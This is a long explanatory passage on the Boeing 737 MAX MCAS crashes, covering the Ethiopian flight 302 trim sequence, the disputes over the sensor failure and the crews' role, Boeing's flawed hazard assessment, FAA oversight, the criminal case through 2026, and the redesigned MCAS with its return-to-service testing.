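On the Ethiopian aircraft, both sensors gave normal readings during the take-off run at Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Just after lift-off, at 08:38:44 local time, the left reading began to swing, and in under a second it reached 74.5 degrees. The right sensor read at most 15.3 degrees. No airliner flies at 74 degrees, but MCAS had no upper limit above which it rejected a reading.

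The left stick shaker started and the captain's airspeed and altitude fell below the first officer's. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, published in April 2019, the captain tried twice to engage the autopilot and succeeded on a third attempt, at about 1,000 feet. It stayed engaged for 33 seconds, during which the crew retracted the flaps. When the autopilot dropped out with the flaps already up, nothing kept MCAS inactive any longer, and it activated five seconds later. The preliminary report gives these trim movements:

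| Time | Event | Trim afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 08:40:00 | MCAS, 9 seconds, from 4.6 units | 2.1 |
| 08:40:12 | Pilots trim nose-up briefly | 2.4 |
| 08:40:20 | MCAS | 0.4 |
| 08:40:28 | Pilots trim nose-up together | 2.3 |
| 08:40:35 | First officer calls for the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 08:40:41 | MCAS command, but no movement | 2.3 |
| 08:43:11 | Two brief nose-up inputs, from 2.1 units | 2.3 |
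| 08:43:20 | MCAS, about 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The first officer named the right remedy 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, far sooner than the crew of flight 043. The trim command at 08:40:41 did not move the stabilizer, which confirms that the trim motor had no power. For the next two and a half minutes the aircraft climbed slowly while both pilots pulled on their columns. The captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer tried the hand wheel and reported about eight seconds later that it was not.

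At 08:43:11 the stabilizer again responded to the electric switches, so someone must have restored the power. The pilots pressed the switch twice, briefly each time. Five seconds after the second press, MCAS drove the stabilizer down again. The nose dropped to 40 degrees below the horizon, and the recording ended at 08:43:44, with the first officer's airspeed reading near 500 knots.

### Why the Ethiopian crew could not trim by hand

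The cutout switches stop the stabilizer where it is but do not move it back. When the Ethiopian crew used them, the stabilizer was at 2.3 units, down from 4.6 before MCAS acted. To stay level, the crew had to hold the elevators up against the stabilizer, which was still pushing the nose down.

Pulling back on the control column made the hand wheels harder to turn. These wheels, beside the pilots' seats, turn a long screw that tilts the stabilizer, which pivots near its rear. To raise the aircraft's nose, the screw has to lower the stabilizer's front edge. But when the pilots pull the column back, the raised elevators push the rear of the tail down, which tends to lever the front edge up. The further out of trim the aircraft is, the harder the pilots must pull and the harder the wheels are to turn.

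Aerodynamic force on the tail at a given deflection rises roughly with the square of airspeed. The crew had selected 238 knots for the climb, but by the end of the two and a half minutes the captain's indicator showed about 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, and the first officer's showed 20 to 25 knots more. Even at the lower reading, the force was about twice what it would have been at the selected speed for the same deflection, since (340/238)² is about 2.0.

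The aircraft flew so fast because the thrust levers stayed at the take-off setting, about 94 percent of fan speed, for most of the flight. The memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, as the Lion Air first officer read them from his checklist, call for 75 percent with the flaps up. But the stick shaker was running, and pilots learn not to reduce thrust near a stall. Reducing thrust also lowers the nose of an aircraft with engines under its wings, and these pilots were already struggling to hold the nose up.

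Boeing's training manual advised crews to make the trim wheel easier to turn by bringing the aircraft towards the speed at which it would be in trim, and noted that turning the wheel might take both pilots. Manuals for early 737s described another method, in which the pilots let go of the column to take the load off the elevators, turned the wheel while the nose dropped, then pulled up and repeated the process. The aircraft loses height during this manoeuvre, and Ethiopian 302 never climbed much more than a mile above the airport.

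The pilots had a better opportunity to correct the trim before the cutout. The electric motor was strong enough to move the stabilizer, and had just moved it from 0.4 to 2.3 units. If the pilots had held the switch for several seconds longer, they could have cut the power with the aircraft close to trim. At 08:43:11, a long press would also have raised the nose and kept MCAS from acting. The recorder data do not show why the presses were so short.

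The crew of Flight 043 used the same switches and could turn the trim wheel, so the cutout procedure could work. Whether it did depended on how far the stabilizer had moved and how fast the aircraft was flying when the crew cut power to the trim motor.

### Electrical fault or bird strike

The investigators never agreed on why the Ethiopian sensor failed. When the preliminary report was presented, Ethiopian officials denied that a foreign object had damaged the sensor, according to AIN's *Ethiopian Max Pilots Followed Boeing Emergency Procedures* (2019). The final report by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), attributed the false reading to electrical problems in the aircraft. Supporters of this view cite unexplained electrical anomalies before the crash and the absence of any bird remains or broken vane.

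The NTSB concluded that the vane broke off when it hit a foreign object, most likely a bird. It said the final report left out evidence for this that it had given the Ethiopian bureau. In comments reproduced by the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, it also called the electrical finding "unsupported by evidence". It complained that the bureau had made substantive changes to the report after the NTSB reviewed it.

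Several recorded details are consistent with the sensor having lost its vane. The reading jumped within a second, at a height of about 50 feet, where birds are common. The left sensor's vane heater registered a fault a few seconds later. Without the vane, the sensor's internal counterweight can swing to an extreme position and hold the shaft there.

The heater fault alone is ambiguous, because a wiring problem could also have caused it. But when a wire broke inside the Lion Air aircraft's first sensor, the computers rejected the signal and displayed flags. An electrical fault on the Ethiopian aircraft would have had to produce a false angle that passed the circuit checks and disable the heater at nearly the same time. A single blow to the vane is a simpler explanation for both the false angle and the heater fault.

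The missing debris is weaker evidence against a bird strike than it seems. Fear of Landing's *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302* (2023), an aviation writer's account of the dispute, notes that searchers did not cover the area by taxiway D, where the vane might have fallen. A bird strike is therefore the much more likely cause, though nobody can prove it without the vane.

MCAS would have responded in the same way to a bird strike or an electrical fault, but the cause matters for prevention. A bird usually hits one side of an aircraft, so the opposite sensor would still give a true reading, whereas a fault in a shared electrical supply might corrupt both readings.

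### How far the crews contributed

The Ethiopian final report names MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs as the probable cause and describes their effect as unrecoverable, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. In December 2022, the NTSB agreed that those inputs belonged in the probable cause but disagreed that their effect was unrecoverable. In its view, a crew that followed the procedures then in force could have saved the aircraft.

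France's accident bureau, the BEA, whose laboratory had read the flight recorders, also thought the crew's actions and poor coordination had played a part. In comments quoted by Flightradar24, it stressed the period "before the first MCAS activation". Some people involved in the inquiry thought pilot performance had played a greater role than the design, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

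The case against the Ethiopian crew is that, with the stick shaker running, they tried to engage the autopilot, retracted the flaps, left the thrust at its take-off setting and cut the power to the trim motor while the aircraft was well out of trim. They also had information that the Lion Air crews lacked, because Boeing had sent every MAX operator a bulletin four months earlier. The NTSB cited this bulletin when it called the Ethiopian finding about missing documentation misleading. In the bulletin, Boeing directed crews to the runaway stabilizer procedure and added in a note that they could use electric trim to relieve the column forces before moving the cutout switches, but it did not make this a required step.

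For flight 610, KNKT documents weaknesses in both pilots' performance that predate the accident. The first officer's training records repeatedly mention difficulty handling the aircraft, and a 2017 entry says he misunderstood how to recover from a stall. According to the captain's records, his crew coordination needed to improve. Both problems reappeared on the flight, in the slow search for the checklist and the silent handover. The previous night's crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely.

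That comparison is weaker than it looks. The captain of flight 043 knew about the new sensor, and a third pilot could watch the aircraft's path while the other two were busy. Even so, MCAS activated 12 times before the crew used the switches, and the captain did not understand what had happened well enough to report it.

Defenders of the pilots also argue that the fault itself caused the confusion others blame them for. A runaway stabilizer typically moves continuously, but MCAS moved it in short bursts with pauses between them. The noise of the moving trim wheel might have alerted the pilots, but KNKT thought the stick shaker could have drowned it out. Investigators who recreated flight 610 in Boeing's engineering simulator found it hard to get through the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, even though they knew what was coming. After two full MCAS movements without correction, one of them described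 the column as "too heavy".

KNKT listed nine contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. Three concern Boeing's assumptions and the reliance on one sensor. The others include the missing guidance, the missing alert, the sensor's repair and the incomplete log. The crew's performance comes last because KNKT listed the factors chronologically and did not rank them.

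On this evidence, better flying could have saved both aircraft, and the NTSB is right that the Ethiopian report should have examined the crew's part more closely. But this does not show that the pilots' errors were a separate cause of similar importance. The BEA emphasizes the time before MCAS acted, but on flight 302 only 76 seconds passed between the sensor failure and the first MCAS movement. Throughout that time, the same broken sensor caused the stick shaker to warn of a stall that did not exist.

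## The safety assessment that relied on quick pilot response

Boeing could let MCAS rely on a single sensor because it had judged, years before the crashes, that pilots would easily cope if the system acted by mistake. It made this judgement in a functional hazard assessment, an early step in certification. In this assessment, the manufacturer works out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed or acted when it should not, and ranks the outcomes by severity. The ranking determines how rare each failure has to be and how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyse it.

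### Hazard classes and permitted failure rates

KNKT describes four classes of severity. The rates below are the highest average rates allowed per flight hour.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | The failure may be "probable" |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
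| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a crew too burdened to perform its tasks reliably | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 1 in 1 billion |

The encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1* gives the same limits for "major" and "catastrophic". KNKT also quotes a limit of one in ten million for "major", from a 1988 FAA circular with only three classes, but uses one in 100,000 to assess MCAS. According to the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), nobody expects to see a failure that meets the catastrophic limit in the entire life of all aircraft of a type.

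The class largely determines whether one sensor is enough. If a false reading could be catastrophic, a single sensor is not allowed, because no single failure, however rare, may cause a catastrophe. If the result would be hazardous, the sensor has to fail less than once in ten million hours, which generally means comparing two sensors. For a major failure, one reasonably reliable sensor is enough.

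KNKT checked the angle-of-attack sensor against these limits. By the time of the Lion Air crash, about 250 MAX aircraft, each with two sensors, had flown a total of about 500,000 hours, and KNKT counted one sensor failure. That is one failure per million sensor-hours, a tenth of the rate allowed for "major" but ten times the rate allowed for "hazardous". A single event is a poor basis for a rate, but Boeing's longer stick-shaker record, about one event in ten million hours, is right at the "hazardous" limit. It is therefore unclear whether a single sensor could have met the "hazardous" limit, but it would have failed the "catastrophic" one on either record.

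The class also determined how much analysis Boeing had to do. For a hazardous or catastrophic failure, a manufacturer normally performs two further studies. A failure modes and effects analysis traces the effects of each component's failure, and a fault tree analysis works back from the unwanted event to everything that could cause it. Boeing did neither for unintended MCAS operation because it had rated that failure "major". KNKT thought a failure modes and effects analysis would have exposed the dependence on one vane.

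### How Boeing arrived at "major"

Boeing made its first assessment in late 2012, in a full-motion engineering simulator. Pilots evaluated two faults, each in level flight and in a wind-up turn. In one, MCAS moved the stabilizer by its full authority, which was 0.6 degrees at the time. In the other, the stabilizer movement was equivalent to a three-second runaway. Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation "major" in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres an airliner ordinarily uses. According to KNKT, the rating was "hazardous" in the wider operational envelope, which includes manoeuvres such as the wind-up turn.

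In 2016, when Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees, it reviewed the assessment and kept the rating. It reasoned that the worst case was still at high speed, where the limit had hardly changed. This reasoning had some basis, because a larger movement at low speed is not necessarily harder for the pilot to counteract.

KNKT contradicts itself on whether Boeing tested the full 2.5 degrees in the simulator. It records in one passage that Boeing evaluated the low-speed case in the simulator and rated it "minor", one class below the final rating, but states in its own analysis that Boeing simulated only the 0.6-degree limit. The NTSB describes pilots re-evaluating the hazard in the motion simulator after the change, which supports the first account but does not settle the question.

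In either version, the pilots faced one movement at a time. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but decided that several were no worse than one, because they assumed the pilot would correct each movement with trim before the next began. They therefore dismissed the fault that later brought down both aircraft.

### The four assumptions and the three seconds

Boeing told the NTSB that it had based the assessment on FAA guidance about how pilots behave. The NTSB lists four of the assumptions:

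1. A crew will readily recognise a movement it did not command, and can counter it by moving the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot will act immediately to reduce any extra force on the controls, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. The crew will follow the emergency steps it has memorised in training.

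Boeing also assumed that the crew would respond within three seconds. KNKT cites FAA guidance on testing automatic flight systems that instead uses three seconds as a minimum delay. When a fault occurs during climb or cruise, the test pilot allows at least one second to notice it, then waits at least three more before starting to recover. The delay is meant to make the test demanding enough and does not measure how long an airline crew needs to understand a fault.

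MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in three seconds, about a third of a full low-speed command. The term "response" covered pulling on the column, using the trim switch and diagnosing the problem, which took very different amounts of time. The Lion Air pilots pulled on the column within two or three seconds, but this no longer stopped the trim. On flight 610 the captain first used the trim switch after ten seconds, and the previous night's crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds to identify a runaway stabilizer.

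Boeing defends these assumptions by saying that it used them on all its models and that the FAA accepted them. The NTSB confirms that they were consistent with the regulations and guidance then in force, and that the FAA's own guidance assumed a pilot would immediately trim away a heavy control force. Boeing followed the rules on this point, but the rules were poor. The NTSB adds that the guidance lets a manufacturer count on correct responses partly because the manufacturer is supposed to have shown that its warnings and controls minimize crew errors. Boeing had not examined the warnings that would accompany a false angle-of-attack reading, so it had not justified its assumption that pilots would respond correctly.

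KNKT identifies a more general weakness: the probability calculation leaves out human error even when the crew is the main protection against a failure. Including even a small rate of error changes the result greatly. Suppose MCAS receives a false angle once per million flight hours, as KNKT estimates, and one crew in a hundred fails to cope. Crashes would then occur once per 100 million hours, which is ten times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. The rate would stay within the limit only if no more than one crew in a thousand failed.

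### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing's engineers created the fault by moving the simulated stabilizer directly, at the same speed and for the same length of time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and saw the nose drop. They let the stabilizer move to the MCAS limit and beyond before recovering. According to KNKT, they could hold the aircraft with the column alone. They could relieve the force with the trim switches and did not need the cutout switches.

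Boeing did not feed a false angle of attack into the simulator, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude warnings to hide the stabilizer movement. They also had no reason to use the wrong checklist. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to the movement regardless of its cause. This has some logic, since many faults can move a stabilizer and one test of the common effect covers them all, but a bad vane can move the stabilizer and set off those warnings at the same time.

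The simulator tests also used test pilots, who know far more than airline pilots about an aircraft's design, although they train to imitate an average crew. KNKT notes that airline pilots took part in a later evaluation, but that evaluation was meant to decide what training MAX pilots would need.

At least one early result should have raised doubts. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS operation and described the result as "catastrophic", investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020. They also found that Boeing had not told the FAA. One slow response does not prove that the rating was wrong, but this one came from a pilot better prepared than most and was direct evidence against the three-second assumption.

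### The NTSB's recommendations and the response

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. In the announcement, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a "gap" between the assumptions behind the certification and the experience of crews facing several alarms at once (NTSB, 2019). He added that the NTSB had not analysed the pilots' actions, which was the task of the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

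Three of the recommendations concern existing designs. The NTSB wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX taking every accompanying alert into account, other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners, and the FAA to notify foreign regulators. In two more, it called for reliable methods of testing assumptions about pilots and for rules requiring those methods. In the last two, it called for cockpit systems that help crews see which action to take first when several alerts sound together. A month later, Sumwalt (2019) warned in his Senate testimony, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, that the FAA was still certifying aircraft by the same process.

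The problem predated 2019. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry, which found that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

Congress was the first to act, passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system works and how it can fail. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that feature to the manufacturer. From the end of 2022, the act also barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without an alerting system that helps the crew set priorities.

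That last requirement would have applied to the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which were still awaiting certification. Boeing argued that pilots were safer with the same alerts on every 737, and in December 2022 Congress exempted both versions in return for other safety changes. Boeing's argument has some merit for pilots who switch between versions, but the exemption leaves the 737 family with the older style of alerting that the NTSB wanted to improve.

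The main change in the FAA's own rules came in August 2024, when *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls. Common criteria make assessments easier to compare, but a manufacturer can apply them correctly and still choose the wrong class if it is mistaken about what pilots will do. The NTSB had asked for ways to catch such mistaken assumptions about pilots.

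### What pilots and FAA staff knew about MCAS

Boeing's manuals for MAX pilots did not describe MCAS. According to KNKT, Boeing proposed leaving it out in discussions with the FAA that began in March 2016, the same month Boeing decided to extend the system to low speeds. The FAA agreed, but nobody recorded the reasons in the minutes. The FAA's July 2017 report on the training 737 pilots would need for the MAX did not list MCAS among the differences from earlier 737s.

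Boeing said it left MCAS out of the manual because the system worked in the background without crew input, pilots were not expected to encounter it in normal flying, and the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer would deal with any malfunction. Boeing could also cite a regulation that bars manuals from including information unrelated to airworthiness or outside the crew's control. KNKT replied that the discussions had never covered a false sensor reading, and that pilots who knew about MCAS would have had a better chance of recognising what it was doing.

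KNKT's argument is the stronger for the Lion Air crews, who had to work out the behaviour of an unknown system while it was acting against them. But the Ethiopian crash happened after Boeing had sent out instructions on the fault, which shows that disclosure has limits.

Different parts of the FAA had different information about MCAS. Before the certification flights, Boeing told FAA flight-test staff about the wider speed range and the 2.5-degree limit, and gave the FAA an updated description of the system. But Boeing did not update its safety assessment of the stabilizer, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known of the change. The FAA's pilot-training evaluators were a third group. Federal prosecutors later charged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS, and Boeing admitted responsibility for their acts.

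Delegation made such gaps more likely. Since 2009, the FAA had authorised a unit inside Boeing to make many certification findings on its behalf. According to FAA guidance, heavy workloads limit the agency's own staff to a small fraction of the work, and they should focus on the items most critical to safety. KNKT found that the FAA had helped review the certification plans that covered MCAS, but concluded that Boeing had failed to submit required documents and that the FAA had supervised Boeing's unit too loosely.

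JATR, the international joint review, attributed the failure mainly to fragmented information. Boeing's documents did not present MCAS as one complete function, and different groups of specialists saw different parts of it. The reviewers thought that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a closer look at a system that used the stabilizer to change how the control column felt.

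The House committee's majority staff reached a harsher conclusion in September 2020, after an 18-month inquiry. They accused Boeing of concealing crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and the FAA of failing in its oversight. As evidence of motive, they cited a 2013 warning by Boeing employees that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more training. They also cited Boeing's promise to Southwest Airlines of a $1 million discount per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator sessions.

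Defenders of the FAA could cite a committee appointed by the US Secretary of Transportation, which found in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was a sound part of it. The two explanations are compatible, because fragmented oversight made it easy for information to go missing and Boeing had a financial reason not to draw attention to that information. The flight-test briefings suggest that Boeing did not hide the larger MCAS from everyone at the FAA.

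### The FAA's decision between the crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring operators to add a warning to the MAX flight manual. According to the NTSB, the warning described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim and a control column that grew steadily heavier. It did not name MCAS, but it told pilots to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight.

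In an analysis dated December 2018, the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. It projected about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft if MCAS stayed as it was, but allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. The analysis became public at a House hearing a year later.

The FAA reasoned that the directive would control the risk in the meantime. Fifteen accidents over 45 years would average one every three years, in a fleet nearly 20 times as large as the one in service when flight 610 crashed. At that rate, another accident seemed unlikely in the few months before the software arrived.

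But the low figure depended on the same kind of assumption that had produced the "major" rating. Neither of the two crews who had met the fault by then had identified it within ten seconds. The FAA had no test showing that its directive would make crews much more likely to do so, though it may have thought it would. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months after the directive, and the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had. Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator later that year, conceded at the hearing that the result had not been satisfactory.

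### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, accusing it of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. The charge did not cover the decision to use a single sensor or the quality of the safety assessment. On the same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines.

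Only one person has stood trial, Mark Forkner, formerly Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat whose own colleagues had not told him about the changes, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. That October, the judge in the Boeing case ruled that relatives of the dead were crime victims in the legal sense, because the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, its page on the case, the later steps were these:

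| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The department finds that Boeing has breached the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme against fraud |
| July 2024 | Boeing and the department submit a proposed guilty plea |
| December 2024 | The court rejects it |
| May 2025 | The two sides sign a non-prosecution agreement |
| November 2025 | The court dismisses the charge at the department's request |

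Fortune (2025) reported that under the 2025 agreement, Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and internal safety measures. Boeing may choose its own compliance consultant and does not have to accept an independent monitor. The Justice Department defended the deal by arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families actively supported the deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Judge Reed O'Connor called the opposing families' arguments compelling but held that he could not block a dismissal merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest.

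The families lost their appeal on 31 March 2026. Three judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 deal, and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. They also declined to consider the 2021 agreement, which was no longer binding once Boeing breached it. The same court had called an earlier challenge to that agreement premature in 2023. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer protested that their case had first been treated as too early and then as too late. That is a fair description of the result. A lower court had found in 2023 that the department broke the law by negotiating the first deal without consulting the families, but no court ever gave them a remedy.

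The appeals judges attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. This explanation matches the criminal charge but is much narrower than the accident investigators' findings. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee who died in one of the crashes (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). A $444.5 million fund for the estates of all 346 victims was due to start paying out in September (Ryan, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, 2026), which would give each estate about $1.28 million if divided equally. Boeing has no criminal conviction over the MAX, but the Department of Justice can bring the conspiracy charge again if the company breaches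 the 2025 agreement.

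## The redesigned MCAS

By 27 March 2019, 17 days after the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had a first version of the new MCAS software. According to AIN's *Boeing Details 737 Max Updates* (2019), Boeing said that pilots could now always overcome MCAS by pulling on the column, and that it knew of no failure that would make MCAS act repeatedly. The FAA approved the aircraft's return on 18 November 2020, after widening its review from MCAS to the whole Speed Trim System. It had also made its requirements stricter. After any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight could no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure, as it had in Boeing's original assessment.

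### The new logic

As the FAA describes it, the approved software works as follows:

1. Each flight control computer receives the angle of attack from both sensors, where the original used only the one on its own side.
2. Once the flaps are up, the computer compares the two readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for longer than a set time, it switches off MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System until the end of the flight, and a SPEED TRIM FAIL light comes on.
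3. If the readings agree to within 5.5 degrees, the computer takes the middle one of three numbers: the two current readings and the value it used last.
4. MCAS acts only if this value rises from below the threshold to above it while the flaps are already up and a pilot is flying by hand.
5. It then gives one nose-down command of at most 2.5 degrees. The movement pauses if a pilot uses the trim switches. It can resume afterwards if the angle is still rising, but only for the unused part of the same command.
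6. When the angle has fallen well below the threshold, MCAS reverses its own movement, allowing for any trimming by the pilot, and is ready for another event.
7. The computer also compares the stabilizer's position with its position when MCAS first acted. If the difference reaches a limit, the computer switches off MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. The limit leaves enough elevator movement for the pilot to hold the aircraft level with the column alone.

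Boeing chose 5.5 degrees because two healthy sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage can briefly disagree. The middle-value rule in step 3 handles errors too small to exceed that limit. If the last value was 3 degrees and the sensors now read 4 and 8, the computer uses the middle number, 4. It therefore follows the lower reading while the angle is rising, so a vane that reads a few degrees too high does not trigger MCAS early. While the angle is falling, the computer follows the higher reading, so the same error delays the stabilizer's return.

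The two sensors' readings differed by 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and by about 59 on the Ethiopian one, so step 2 would have switched MCAS off on both. Step 4 would probably have kept it from acting even without the comparison, because both false readings were already high before the flaps came up. If MCAS had acted anyway, step 5 would have limited it to one command. In the last minute of flight 610, the first officer's short presses on the trim switch would then have slowly raised the nose instead of starting MCAS again. Step 7 covers a reading that repeatedly crosses the threshold and so triggers several commands.

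Pulling back on the column still does not interrupt MCAS, but it can now always hold the nose up.

MCAS can still run on one sensor, but only when the other sensor's wiring has failed and the computer has rejected its signal. A false reading from the remaining sensor could then activate MCAS, though only for a single command. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

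A separate change deals with faults inside a flight control computer, which could move the stabilizer even if both sensors were correct. Each computer now calculates what trim command the other should be giving and compares it with the actual command. After a total of one second of disagreement, it takes over and blocks the other computer's commands. At MCAS's rate, the stabilizer moves about a quarter of a degree in that time. Both computers use the same data for this check, so it can detect a faulty computer but not a faulty sensor.

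### Why the aircraft can fly with MCAS off

When two sensors disagree, the computer cannot determine which is wrong, so it disables MCAS entirely. This rules out a false activation, but MCAS may then fail to activate when it is needed.

This is a good exchange because a missed activation does little harm. Without MCAS the column is too light in a few rare situations, but the pilot can still control the aircraft. FAA pilots flew tests to confirm that the aircraft could continue and land safely after a complete failure of the Speed Trim System, including MCAS. In March 2019, using an early version of the new software, the FAA's training evaluators also compared the MAX with the previous 737 in simulators. They flew approaches to a stall, recoveries from steep banks and escapes from sudden wind changes, and found no difference in handling between the two models, either with MCAS working or with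 it failed.

According to the FAA, Boeing kept MCAS, even if pilots cannot tell the difference when it is off, because the rules on column force still require it and Boeing had not proposed a comparable replacement. The requirement is also reasonable on safety grounds, because it provides a margin on every flight over the life of the fleet, whereas a crew whose MCAS has switched itself off only has to complete one flight without that margin.

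### Alerts, checklists and training

Most of the other changes concern what the crew would see and do after a sensor failure.

| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| AOA DISAGREE works on every MAX | The alert was missing on aircraft without the optional indicator |
| The Runaway Stabilizer checklist covers any movement that does not suit the flight conditions, as well as continuous movement | MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, which did not look like a typical runaway |
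| The same checklist makes controlling speed with the thrust levers and relieving column force with electric trim memorised steps | The Ethiopian crew cut the power while far out of trim, and the aircraft then flew too fast for them to trim by hand |
| The Airspeed Unreliable checklist offers a way to find the reliable airspeed without the reference tables | The old method needed a steady aircraft |
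| Pilots practise a false high angle at take-off, and trimming by hand after a runaway, in a simulator | MAX crews had not had to train for either in a simulator |
| Repair shops make an independent final check of each sensor, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before its return | The Lion Air sensor left the repair shop with a large error |

The AOA DISAGREE alert and the MCAS comparison use different limits. The alert still appears only when the sensor readings differ by 10 degrees for 10 seconds, so a difference of 7 degrees would switch MCAS off without triggering it. The crew would instead see SPEED TRIM FAIL, which requires no action.

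After the March 2019 tests, the FAA's evaluators provisionally decided that ground training would be enough. Boeing then had to modify the software several more times, and in September 2020 the FAA evaluated the training again, jointly with the authorities of Brazil, Canada and the European Union. They concluded that every MAX pilot needed simulator sessions, which Boeing had originally added MCAS to avoid.

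### The tests behind the return to service

The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, which included about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and an analysis of more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests. Boeing carried out the failure modes and fault tree analyses of unintended MCAS operation that it had skipped the first time, and combined the results in one document covering the system from sensor to stabilizer. The FAA concluded that no failure of the Speed Trim System now required exceptional skill or an immediate response from the pilots.

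Four airline crews, three American and one foreign, then flew realistic scenarios in an engineering simulator. Each crew faced at least four of seven faults, including a vane reading 40 degrees too high and a vane that broke off during take-off. Unlike Boeing's earlier tests, these included the false angle reading, so they imitated the accidents much better. The FAA judged the workload manageable for a properly trained crew.

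Four crews are too few to show that nearly all crews would cope. If one crew in ten could not, all four would still succeed about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The result would offer little reassurance about the original design, which needed pilots to rescue the aircraft. It is more reassuring about the new design, because a pilot who responds slowly still has enough control from the column.

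To settle concerns about the trim wheel, Boeing calculated the force needed to turn it, checked the figures in flight, and measured on a mock-up how hard pilots could turn it. FAA test pilots confirmed that trimming by hand was adequate even after the most critical failures identified in the new safety analysis. Boeing also had to revise the new software after a STAB OUT OF TRIM light came on during flight testing because the two computers were working from slightly different data.

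### The dispute over silencing the stick shaker

After the redesign, a faulty vane could still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the airspeed and altitude readings on its side. Regulators disagreed about how much this mattered.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed the entire flight control system because it was concerned about the system's overall integrity, according to EASA's *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*. AVweb's *Canada, Europe Add MAX Fixes* lists three further changes the agency wanted: a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker, the use of both angle sensors by systems other than MCAS, and redundancy equivalent to a third source of angle data. Canada mainly wanted pilots to be able to silence the stick shaker. Transport Canada (2020) called it "loud and intrusive" and required a procedure for the captain to disable it.

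The only way at the time was to pull a circuit breaker on an overhead panel behind the pilots. AviationPros' *Canada Validates Boeing 737 MAX Design Changes* describes Canada's plan to mark the right breakers with collars or paint so pilots could find them quickly.

The FAA tested this procedure with six pilots in 42 simulator runs. All of them could eventually pull the breaker, but none could do it with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and it distracted them from flying. One had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the shaker but caused other faults that were hard to recognise. The FAA decided that the procedure added more risk than it removed and left it out of its checklist, but accepted that other countries might choose differently.

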